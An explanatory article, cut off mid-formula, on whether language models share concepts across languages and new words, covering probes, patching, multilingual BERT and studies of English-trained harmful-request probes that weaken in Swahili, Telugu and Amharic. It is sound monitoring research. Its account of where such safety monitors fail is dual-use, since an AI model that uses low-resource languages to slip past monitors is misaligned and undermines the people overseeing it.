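# Testing whether language models' concepts transfer across languages and to new terms

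## What it means for a concept to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and most such models learn from text in dozens of languages. They can translate, and they can answer questions in one language about a document in another. A skill that engineers train into them in English often appears in other languages too, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. If a user makes up a word and explains it in a sentence, a model can also use that word sensibly. Both abilities raise the question of whether the model has one representation for what several words have in common or a separate one for each word.

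*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the question of transfer with the English word "cat" and the French word "chat". A model that translates one into the other correctly may have a single concept, CAT, for which "cat", "chat" and the German "Katze" and "Kater" are all labels. Or it may have separate English and French entries, each with its own associations, and a learned link between them. A concept in this sense is whatever a set of words or inputs have in common for the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and allows for concepts that no human language has a word for. One label can also stand for two concepts, as "bank" does, and only the rest of the sentence determines which is meant.

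A model could translate "cat" as "chat" through a concept shared across languages or through a link between separate English and French entries. Testing more words does not distinguish the two, because a complete enough set of links gets every word right. Training might be expected to favour a shared concept, which needs only ten labels to cover ten languages, whereas linking them pairwise takes ninety one-way links per concept. Researchers still have to check whether models actually share concepts, and the answer matters for safety training. Dumas and colleagues point out that safety training on English data alone carries over to other languages, which a shared representation would explain. If the languages had separate entries, the training would affect French only to the extent that the links allowed.

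### Looking inside the model

A prompt might list five English words with their French translations and then end with "cat", an arrow or dash, and an opening quotation mark. The model has to supply the French word for "cat".

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. "Cat" is usually a single token, but the French "nuage" (cloud) is split and begins with the token "nu". An invented word such as "plest" is also usually split into several tokens. Because an answer can span more than one token, experimenters often score only the first.

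The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 2 7B, the model that Dumas and colleagues studied first). Each layer computes something from the vectors at the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to what is already there:

$$r_{t,j} = r_{t,j-1} + u_{t,j}$$

Here $r_{t,j}$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $j$, and $u_{t,j}$ is the vector that layer adds. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the end of the prompt into a probability for every possible next token. Most of the probability should fall on the start of "chat".

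An activation is the vector at one token and one layer, such as the vector at "cat" after layer 15. It will contain information about more than the animal, which may include the word's language, its place in the sentence and the translation task.

A direction is a vector in activation space along which the presence of a concept varies. A simple way to find a direction for CAT is to subtract the average activation at words for other things from the average activation at words for cats. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found this way may be only one of several structures the model has for the concept, and that some concepts may lie on curved surfaces instead of straight lines.

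A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations. For example, they collect English sentences that mention cats and others that don't, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

Activation patching changes a model's computation while it runs. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about "dog" and saves the activation at that word, then runs it on the same prompt about "cat" and replaces the activation there with the saved one. If the output switches from "chat" to "chien", the copied activation carried the information that decides which animal the model names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of patching. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is enough to restore a behaviour,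 and the reverse tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

### Three claims about "cat" and "chat"

"The model has the same concept in both languages" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

1. Readability: an observer can read CAT from the activations in English and also in French.
2. Shared storage: the model encodes CAT in the same way in both languages.
3. Shared use: the model produces its output by way of that common representation.

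Probes test whether a concept can be read from a model's representations. One probe trained in English and another trained in French are enough to show that the concept is readable in both languages, but the two may rely on quite different directions. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples, so researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels as a control and subtract the accuracy it reaches there, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. Even a good score does not mean that the model relies on the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance, although it was noise for the model's task.

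To test whether a model stores a concept the same way in English and French, researchers apply the English probe to French activations without refitting it, or measure how similar the two sets of activations are. "The same way" can have a weaker or a stricter meaning. The weaker one requires only a shared subspace, a small set of directions that both languages use for a kind of content. The stricter one, identity alignment, requires each concept to have the same direction in both languages. A model could use the same few directions for animals in both languages but still represent CAT in one language with the direction it uses for DOG in the other.

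Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, produced a case of this kind. They trained a small one-layer model on arithmetic modulo 113, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, and they wrote the problems in two artificial "languages" that had no number token in common. When the training consisted of addition alone, the answers in the two languages came to occupy closely overlapping subspaces. Yet the average cosine between the vectors for the same number was 0.015, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The reason is a symmetry of addition. Multiply every number that goes into a sum by some $k$ other than zero, add a constant $\delta$, and relabel the answers to match:

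$$(ka + \delta) + (kb + \delta) = k(a + b) + 2\delta$$

The 113 numbers can be relabeled in 12,656 ways that keep every equation true, so the addition problems don't determine which token in one language corresponds to "seven" in the other. When Riemenschneider and Frank added a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, only one consistent labeling remained and the cosine rose to 0.843. As a control, they instead added a second copy of the addition task, which could not remove any of the ambiguity. Natural languages describe a world with far more relations than addition, so the matches between their concepts are probably much better determined than those between these numbers. Still, the experiment shows that two languages can share a subspace without identity alignment, so a test for a shared subspace should not count as a test for identity alignment.

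Shared use calls for an intervention. Dumas and colleagues object to similarity scores and probes on exactly this ground: both describe the activations and leave open what the model does with them. But a single successful patch does not settle the matter either. Suppose an experimenter copies the activation at the German "Katze" into a prompt that asks for French, and the model answers "chat". The later layers may have picked up a common CAT. They may equally have recognised a German entry and followed a link from German to French. Dumas and colleagues therefore state the two possibilities separately. If concept and language are independent, the activation at a word splits into two parts,

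$$z = z_{\text{CAT}} + z_{\text{German}},$$

which lie in separate subspaces, so that one can change the language and keep the concept. If they are entangled, no such split exists. This is the reason they went on to average a concept's activations over several languages, since an average of separate entries ought to be useless to the model.

Testing whether a concept can be read from a model and testing whether the model uses it can also produce different results. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes for subject–verb agreement in seventeen languages on the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B and applied each probe to the other sixteen. Accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between languages increased (correlation −0.66). Rahbar then added each probe's direction to the residual stream while the model processed another language, and measured the change in its preference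 for the grammatical sentence. Directions from all seventeen languages had a larger average effect than random directions of the same size, and this advantage showed no reliable decline with distance. This included the directions from Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, whose probes had done no better than guessing in their own language. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. These results come from one preprint on one fairly small model, and with seventeen languages the study could easily have missed a weak trend with distance.

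### Multilingual BERT

This line of research began in 2019 with multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training data didn't mark which language a text was in or which sentences were translations of each other. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it further on a task in one language and tested it on the same task in another. After training on Urdu sentences with labelled parts of speech, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts. From English to Japanese, its accuracy was 49%. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found competitive transfer on five tasks across 39 languages.

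Pires and colleagues also did an early study of how the two languages are stored. They averaged the difference between the activations of English sentences and their German translations, added this average to each English sentence's activations, and checked whether the nearest German sentence was the right translation. In all but the lowest layers, it was right more than half the time. So English and German sentences had activations in different places but shared much of their arrangement. Pires and colleagues proposed that numbers, web addresses and other strings common to many languages pull the words around them into a common space.

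The explanation that transfer depends on text shared between languages did not hold up well. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, built a "Fake-English" by replacing every character of English text with one that occurs in no other language. This removed the overlap but kept the grammar and word frequencies. Models trained on Fake-English and a second language lost only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points when they transferred a sentence-inference task to Spanish, Hindi or Russian. Scrambling the word order in training reduced accuracy far more, from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, likewise lost about one point on the same kind of task after removing all common strings. They found that transfer depended on whether the languages passed through the same layers.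 When each language had its own input vectors and its own lower six of the eight layers, accuracy on Russian and Chinese fell from about 68% to about 35%, close to guessing among three answers. They suspected that a model saves capacity by aligning texts of similar meaning, and their results give some support to this economy argument. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) found that the lower part of multilingual BERT aligns the languages, and that a part above it carries out the task in much the same way whatever the language.

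These experiments identify the training conditions under which transfer appears. Because they score whole tasks, they provide little evidence about whether a finished model has one CAT concept or two.

### New terms

A new term is a label that the model has not encountered with the intended meaning. Researchers can introduce it through a definition, examples or further training. An invented word such as "plest" works well because it has no earlier meaning. For example, the prompt could define a plest as a small house animal that purrs.

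At a minimum, a model can repeat the label, for example by completing "my neighbour feeds her" with "plest". It can do this without understanding the word, by copying a recent word into a suitable gap. A model can also substitute a known synonym, which can be tested by asking for the French translation of "plest" or its ordinary English name. Inference is more demanding. A model asked what a young plest is called should answer "kitten", a word that the definition did not contain. Inference questions need to be chosen carefully, because some can be answered without the label. For example, the words "animal that purrs" are enough to answer "Does a plest lay eggs?"

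All of this assumes that "plest" means CAT, a concept the model already has. The model then only has to attach a label to that concept, and once it does, it can use everything it has learned about cats. Learning a new concept is different. *Acquiring a Single New Word* (Carey and Bartlett, 1978), a study of how small children learn words, illustrates this with a child who has so far called wolves "dog". When she hears "wolf", she learns at least that these animals have another name. She may also learn, for the first time, to tell wolves from dogs. In a test, a synonym is therefore the right answer if the new term stands for an existing concept, but even the nearest synonym is a mistake if the term stands for a new one.

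Carey and Bartlett observed that mistake in three-year-olds. They had nursery teachers ask the children for "the chromium one" of two trays, "not the red one", where "chromium" meant olive green, and tested them a week or more later. After a second round ten weeks later, two of the nineteen children treated "chromium" as another word for green. When asked whether chromium was a colour, one of them replied, "I know, green." Others had learned that "chromium" was a colour word but not which colour it named, or that olive had its own name, which they could not recall. One child had everything right. Carey and Bartlett called the quick, partial first step fast mapping and the slow completion extended mapping. Later psychologists focused mainly on fast mapping, and Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, reminded them that fewer than one child in ten had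 linked the word to its colour.

The children resemble language models only loosely. A definition in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights and is lost once the prompt is gone, whereas some of these children remembered what they had learned for ten weeks. The method used with the children applies better to models, and OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a comparable task with invented words in 2020. The control group may be the method's most useful part. Of twenty children who had never heard "chromium", six picked olive when asked to find it, perhaps because it looked like the odd one out. Ten of the nineteen who had heard the word picked olive in the second round, which is much less impressive given the control group's six. The equivalent control for a model is to ask about "plest" before defining it.

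## Training a probe in one language and testing it in others

Several recent studies have tested whether a probe for harmful requests transfers between languages, because most safety data is in English and developers need to know whether a monitor trained on English also works in a language such as Swahili. Two of them reached different conclusions. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, concluded that models still represent harmfulness in languages with little training text. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran a similar test with harmless prompts that look harmful, and concluded that the representation is worse in languages with less training text.

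### The procedure

The researcher first collects items in the source language, some with the concept and some without. The two groups should be alike in every other respect, because a probe will use any difference between them, including length and topic. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model detects false premises in questions. Its two groups were closely matched because annotators reversed the premise of each question by hand, for example changing "When did Google release ChatGPT?" to "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"

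Each translated item keeps its original label, so a bad translation can look like a failure of the model. For example, if a program translates a harmless figure of speech literally, the Swahili version may be harmful but still be labeled "harmless". Xiao and colleagues translated their questions with GPT-4o and had linguists check the results. A cheaper check is back-translation, in which a program translates each item back into English and the researcher measures how similar the result is to the original.

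Next, the researcher runs the model on every item and saves one activation for each. For a whole request, this is usually the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the entire request by then. In chat models, the prompt ends with a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, so the last token is the same in every language. Transfer also depends on the layer. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Xiao and colleagues found that probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, with a decline in the final layers. If the test is meant to use no target-language data, the researcher has to choose the layer using only source-language results.

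The probe is fitted only on the source language. The simplest kind is a difference-of-means direction. For harmful requests, let $\mu_H$ be the average activation over the harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ the average over the harmless ones. Then

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and the score $s(x)$ measures how far it lies along the direction $v$. A logistic probe instead learns a weight for each number in the activation and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

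$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h(x) + b)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The last term penalises large weights. It is needed because an activation has thousands of numbers and a study may have only a few hundred prompts, so that some set of weights will separate almost any two groups.

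Before going further, the researcher checks the probe on source-language items that it wasn't trained on. As Rahbar points out, a transfer score means little if the probe doesn't work in its own language. The researcher then applies the same $v$, or the same $w$ and $b$, to the activations in every other language and computes the AUROC. This compares each of the $n_+$ positive items with each of the $n_-$ negative ones and counts a tie as half:

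$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{x \in P}\sum_{x' \in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x) > s(x')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(x) = s(x')]\Big)$$

### When all the scores shift

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a researcher uses the English scores below to set the threshold at 3.5, and every prompt scores 5 points lower in Swahili.

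| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Correct at threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0.94 | 7 of 8 |
| Swahili | −1, 1, 2, 4 | −5, −4, −2, 0 | 0.94 | 5 of 8 |

In both languages, the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, but the monitor misses three of the four harmful prompts in Swahili. Lowering the threshold to −1.5 would bring it back to seven correct answers out of eight.

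Such a shift occurs whenever the Swahili activations equal the English ones plus some constant vector $\delta$, since

$$(h(x) + \delta)^\top v = h(x)^\top v + \delta^\top v,$$

and the last term is the same for every prompt. Researchers call this a calibration problem. The activations separate the two groups as well as before, and only the threshold is wrong. If the AUROC itself falls, the harmful and harmless scores overlap more, and moving the threshold can't undo that.

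Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't distinguish the two problems. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy: at layer 19, an English probe for false premises fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. They then corrected each target-language activation by the difference between the languages' averages,

$$h_{\text{shifted}}(x) = h(x) + (\mu_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{target}}).$$

With a linear probe, this correction shifts every score by the same amount, so any accuracy it recovers had been lost to miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues found that the correction improved transfer, and that a linear map fitted on parallel questions closed most of the remaining gap. A linear map can also rotate and stretch the activations, so part of the gap probably came from differences in direction.

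### Harmfulness in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, and seven others had between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used Google Translate for all the translations. When they translated the harmful prompts back from the low-resource languages, the results had an average similarity to the originals of between 88 and 94 out of 100.

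They computed a single difference-of-means direction from all ten high-resource languages. This makes the test somewhat easier than transfer from English alone, because averaging over ten languages should remove some of what is peculiar to each. On 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language, the direction had an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values in low-resource languages were far above 0.5. But in all three models, harmful prompts had a lower average score in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones.

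In the example above, harmful and harmless scores fell by the same amount, but Aziz and colleagues mainly describe a fall in the harmful scores. If the harmless scores fall less, the separation between the two groups also weakens. Their conclusion allows for both possibilities.

To test how much a new threshold would help, they kept the direction fixed and set the threshold using a few prompts from the target language. They chose the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts flagged with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Using one or two prompts of each kind, harmful and harmless, often improved the results on new prompts. Computing a new direction from the same few prompts usually worked less well than keeping the old direction and changing the threshold.

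As a control, Aziz and colleagues used the same target-language prompts to set a threshold for a random direction. A logistic probe restricted to ten directions from the high-resource languages did better than this control in all three models, however many prompts they used. So the few target-language examples alone could not explain the probe's performance.

Aziz and colleagues also added examples from one low-resource language to the training data, then tested the probe on that language and the others. For Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 when the test language was the added one and 0.908 when it wasn't. For Llama, the averages were 0.804 and 0.628, so the correction from the added examples was much more specific to the language they came from. Models tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, and Aziz and colleagues attribute many of these failures to models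 that represent the harm but don't act on it.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A prompt from AdvBench and one from Alpaca usually differ in topic, style and length as well as harmfulness. Balani and Panda found that simply scoring shorter prompts as more harmful gave an AUROC of 0.688 on these collections. They call harmless prompts like Alpaca's easy negatives. Hard negatives lack the concept but resemble items that have it.

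They took theirs from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite for finding models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, including homonyms ("execute a plan"), figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden"). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which Röttger and colleagues made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". On this set the length rule scored 0.534, close to guessing.

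Balani and Panda mistakenly describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts, which are unsafe, as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. But they label these 200 as harmful and the other 250 as harmless, so the mistake seems to be confined to the description.

They translated the prompts into nine languages with NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. For each model, they trained one logistic probe on the easy set in English and another on XSTest in English, then applied each probe to translations of the set it was trained on. The results for English and seven of the nine languages were as follows.

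| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
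| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, transfer is nearly perfect in every case except Aya in Amharic. With hard negatives, it remains nearly perfect in French, weakens in Hindi and drops by about 0.2 in Swahili and Telugu. In Amharic, the Qwen probe is barely better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.496 to 0.601. The languages with the weakest transfer are nearly the same for both models.

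### Translation quality and tokenizer fertility

To test whether poor translations could explain the pattern, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English with the same program and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in short sequences of characters. Languages with lower chrF had larger AUROC drops in Qwen (correlation −0.75). But this depended on Amharic, which had the lowest chrF. Without it, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese make a better comparison because all three have a chrF of about 68, yet their AUROC fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively.

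Back-translation is a weak check for these prompts, though. Suppose the program translates "kill time" word for word into a language where the phrase only means killing. Translating it back would produce "kill time" again and a perfect chrF score, even though the translation had lost the harmless meaning. XSTest consists largely of expressions that are easy to mistranslate this way. It would be better to have speakers of Telugu and Amharic relabel the translations.

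The other possible explanation Balani and Panda examined is tokenizer fertility, which they define as the average number of tokens in the translation per English word. For Qwen it ranges from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. A request split into many tokens may leave a weaker signal at the last token, where the probe is applied. Languages with higher fertility tended to have larger drops in both models, but the correlation was significant only in Aya (0.72, against 0.59 in Qwen). Hindi doesn't fit the pattern. Its fertility in Qwen is slightly higher than Amharic's (5.34 against 5.16), but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

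Balani and Panda then used partial correlations, which measure the relation between two quantities after removing the part of each that a third predicts. Controlling for chrF, the correlation between resource level and the drop was 0.695 in Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 in Aya (p = 0.032). When they also controlled for fertility, it fell to 0.280 in Qwen (p = 0.465) and 0.419 in Aya (p = 0.261). Fertility's correlation with the drop was not significant either after controlling for chrF and resource level. There were too few languages, and high fertility was too common among the low-resource ones, to separate resource level from fertility as explanations for the drop.

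Even the result with chrF alone is fragile. The p-values that Balani and Panda report correspond to seven degrees of freedom, which is right for a plain correlation over nine languages, but controlling for one variable leaves six. With six, the p-values are roughly 0.056 for Qwen and 0.049 for Aya, so the Qwen result is no longer below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Why the two studies disagree

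Balani and Panda argue that Aziz and colleagues' conclusion depends on easy negatives. The tables partly support this, showing that a high AUROC on easy negatives doesn't guarantee a high one on hard negatives. Balani and Panda also claim that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages, but their design makes this harder to establish.

The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, from AdvBench in the easy condition to XSTest in the hard one, so the drop may partly reflect a difference between two kinds of harmful request. Balani and Panda also trained a separate probe on each set and chose its layer separately, which gave layers 13 and 23 in Qwen and layers 3 and 20 in Aya. Layer 23 of Qwen is deeper than the layer where Xiao and colleagues found the best transfer, so some of the loss there could come from depth. Depth is less of a concern for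 Aya, where layer 20 of 32 is nearer the middle and the drops are similar.

A direct test of the earlier claim is missing. It would require training a probe on easy negatives and applying the same probe to hard negatives in every language. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, made this comparison in a single language. He fitted probes on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested them on pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar wording but different requested actions. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.59 and 0.69.

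This suggests that even within one language, a direction learned from easy negatives may track dangerous topics more than harmful intent. If so, Aziz and colleagues may have shown mostly that a concept of dangerous topics transfers across languages. They also tested their classifiers on other harmful prompts, some of which native speakers had translated or written, and Gemma's best classifier still reached a balanced accuracy above 0.9. But the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. On one of these sets, IndoSafety, most of the errors involved less bluntly worded requests, such as those about privacy or misleading information, as one would expect from a probe that relies on topic.

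The English probe trained on XSTest scored 0.997 there, far above Schwarz's results on matched pairs, and it may have learned patterns specific to the test suite. For instance, some of XSTest's safe prompts are requests set in video games. A length rule would not detect such cues. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a more suitable control, a classifier that has access only to the wording of the items. The probe has to score higher than this classifier, which is trained on the same source set and applied unchanged to the same target set.

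This control has been applied to transfer between sets of true and false statements. A wording classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong. A published truth probe got 7% of them right in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion. The control needs adjusting for transfer across languages, since English words rarely occur in Amharic text. One could run the wording classifier on back-translations.

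Another possible explanation is that the models barely understand some of these languages. A model may be able to tell an AdvBench prompt from a request for a recipe just by recognising the Amharic word for "bomb", but it has to understand the whole phrase to tell "kill a Python process" from "kill a person". Aziz and colleagues tested their models in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Before any intervention, accuracy ranged from 23% to about 35%. Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies used, scored 26.9% in Swahili and 26.2% in Amharic. A model that understands a language this poorly could fail on hard negatives for almost any concept, so a low AUROC would be weak evidence about harmfulness in particular. Researchers could test this by asking the model what each XSTest prompt is about and repeating the analysis on the prompts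 it understands.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, obtained a more pessimistic result still. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one in English, and $r_\ell$ is the same difference in another language, they measured

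$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^\top r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

The numerator is the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless score along the English direction. For the literal translations, at layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained component was below 10% in eleven of twelve combinations of model and language, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. It was negative in six combinations, where harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

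These figures are hard to reconcile with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report for Swahili and Amharic. The discrepancy could arise because the two groups used different harmful prompts, because they used different layers, or because Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone. Oppong and colleagues also found that an English logistic probe assigned Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe in Mistral, where the retained component was negative. A general upward shift in the Swahili scores could produce that result even if the probe did not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

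They too regard comprehension and tokenization as possible confounders. Native speakers judged that the models understood most of these languages poorly, and the Amharic output was often corrupted. But Mistral gave a coherent Swahili answer to a harmful request, so poor comprehension can't explain every failure.

The evidence suggests that a coarse distinction between dangerous and ordinary requests transfers to many low-resource languages, at least for the prompts that Aziz and colleagues used. For finer distinctions, probes trained on English work well in high-resource languages but poorly in Swahili, Telugu and Amharic. It is still unclear whether the concept of harm fails to transfer or the model fails to understand the sentence.

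### Truth, grammar and other concepts

A low transfer score could also mean either that the information is absent in the target language or that it lies in a different direction there. A probe trained in the target language can distinguish these cases, but Balani and Panda didn't train one. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) used such probes to distinguish true claims from false ones. They presented 1,500 true and false claims to eight models in eight languages. In Arabic, the verdicts of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of only 0.523, while a linear probe on the same model's activations reached 0.871. Across all the models and the seven non-English languages, the probes averaged 0.910 and the models' verdicts 0.823.

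Ahmad and colleagues use a toy example to show how a model can hold information that an English probe misses. In English, two true claims have activations $(2, \pm 1, 0)$ and two false ones $(-2, \pm 1, 0)$, so the first coordinate separates them. In Arabic, the true claims are at $(4, 7, 0)$ and $(6, 7, 0)$ and the false ones at $(4, 3, 0)$ and $(6, 3, 0)$, so only the second coordinate separates them. A probe trained in English would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 in Arabic, although one trained in Arabic would be perfect. Riemenschneider and Frank's addition-only model had a comparable mismatch, since it represented the same number along unrelated directions in its two languages.

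This could explain Qwen's 0.561 in Amharic. If so, the model represents harmfulness in Amharic, but differently than in English. But Ahmad and colleagues tested no low-resource languages, so their results don't show that this is the explanation.

The false-premise questions of Xiao and colleagues give better evidence on whether closely matched items always prevent transfer to low-resource languages. Their pairs differ by as little as one name, yet accuracy in Khmer, a low-resource language in their study, fell only to 79%, a much smaller drop than Balani and Panda found in Amharic. Xiao and colleagues had far more training data, about 64,000 questions across eight languages, and their checked translations probably helped too. How much accuracy drops on hard negatives may therefore depend heavily on the concept and the data.

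Researchers can also avoid translation by using test items written in each language. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell ordinary English sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then tested it on existing collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in six other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.73 in Dutch, 0.70 in Italian and Japanese, 0.67 in Chinese and 0.65 in Russian.

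These values are modest compared with those for harmfulness, but the errors in the test sentences were subtler than those in the training data. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues scored each sentence by the probability that the model assigned to it, averaged over its tokens. The probe beat this baseline in all six languages. The researchers also tested the English probe on pairs of grammatical English sentences that differed in plausibility. It did worse than the baseline on these pairs, which suggests that it wasn't simply detecting odd sentences.

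When the items in each language come from different sources, poor results in one language are hard to interpret. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 encodes emotions in similar subspaces in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. The German data came from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century plays, the Hindi data from short stories and the Italian data from YouTube and Facebook comments. Similarity across such different texts is good evidence of a shared subspace, though not of identity alignment. But if the German results had been poor, it would have been unclear whether the language or the age of the plays was the cause.

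Poor comprehension is also a concern for other concepts. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's hidden activations to find made-up answers. With Mistral 7B, it scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one benchmark, and Amharic was the hardest of the four languages tested. The paper's proposed explanation is that the underlying models recall few facts in Amharic, so the detector has poorer activations to work from.

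The choice of source language can change the result too, and the studies disagree about how. Wang and colleagues found that grammar probes trained in English transferred better than those trained in other languages, and suggest that this may be because English dominates the training data. Xiao and colleagues found that probes trained in Khmer held up better in other languages than English probes did in Khmer. Part of the reason may be that Xiao and colleagues compare each probe with its accuracy in its own language, and a Khmer probe's accuracy starts lower, so it has less room to fall.

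## Measuring similarity between languages, and why it can mislead

A similarity measure compares a model's activations in two languages without a probe. The researcher collects matched items, such as translated sentences or the words for the same hundred objects, and records one activation per item in each language. A formula reduces the two sets of activations to a single number. The items don't need labels such as "harmful" or "true", and the result covers many concepts at once. But the three common measures define similarity differently, so two languages can score 1 on one measure and 0 on another.

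### Three measures

Let $x_c$ be the English activation for concept $c$ and $y_c$ the French one, each averaged over several sentences. The two languages usually differ by some constant vector, like the shift that lowered every Swahili score in the example above. To remove it, the researcher centres each language by subtracting its average over all $n$ concepts, which gives $\tilde{x}_c = x_c - \bar{x}$ and $\tilde{y}_c = y_c - \bar{y}$. The matched cosine is then

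$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\frac{\tilde{x}_c^\top \tilde{y}_c}{\lVert \tilde{x}_c\rVert\,\lVert \tilde{y}_c\rVert}.$$

This measure equals 1 when every concept has the same direction in both languages, so it tests identity alignment. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or on the average difference between the languages. Rotating all the French vectors together can lower it to 0, so a low value doesn't mean that the languages are unrelated.

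Subspace overlap tests for a shared subspace. The researcher stacks the centred English vectors into a matrix $\tilde{X}$, one row per concept, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions along which they vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix $B_{\text{en}}$, and the French vectors give $B_{\text{fr}}$ in the same way. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\big(B_{\text{en}}^\top B_{\text{fr}}\big),$$

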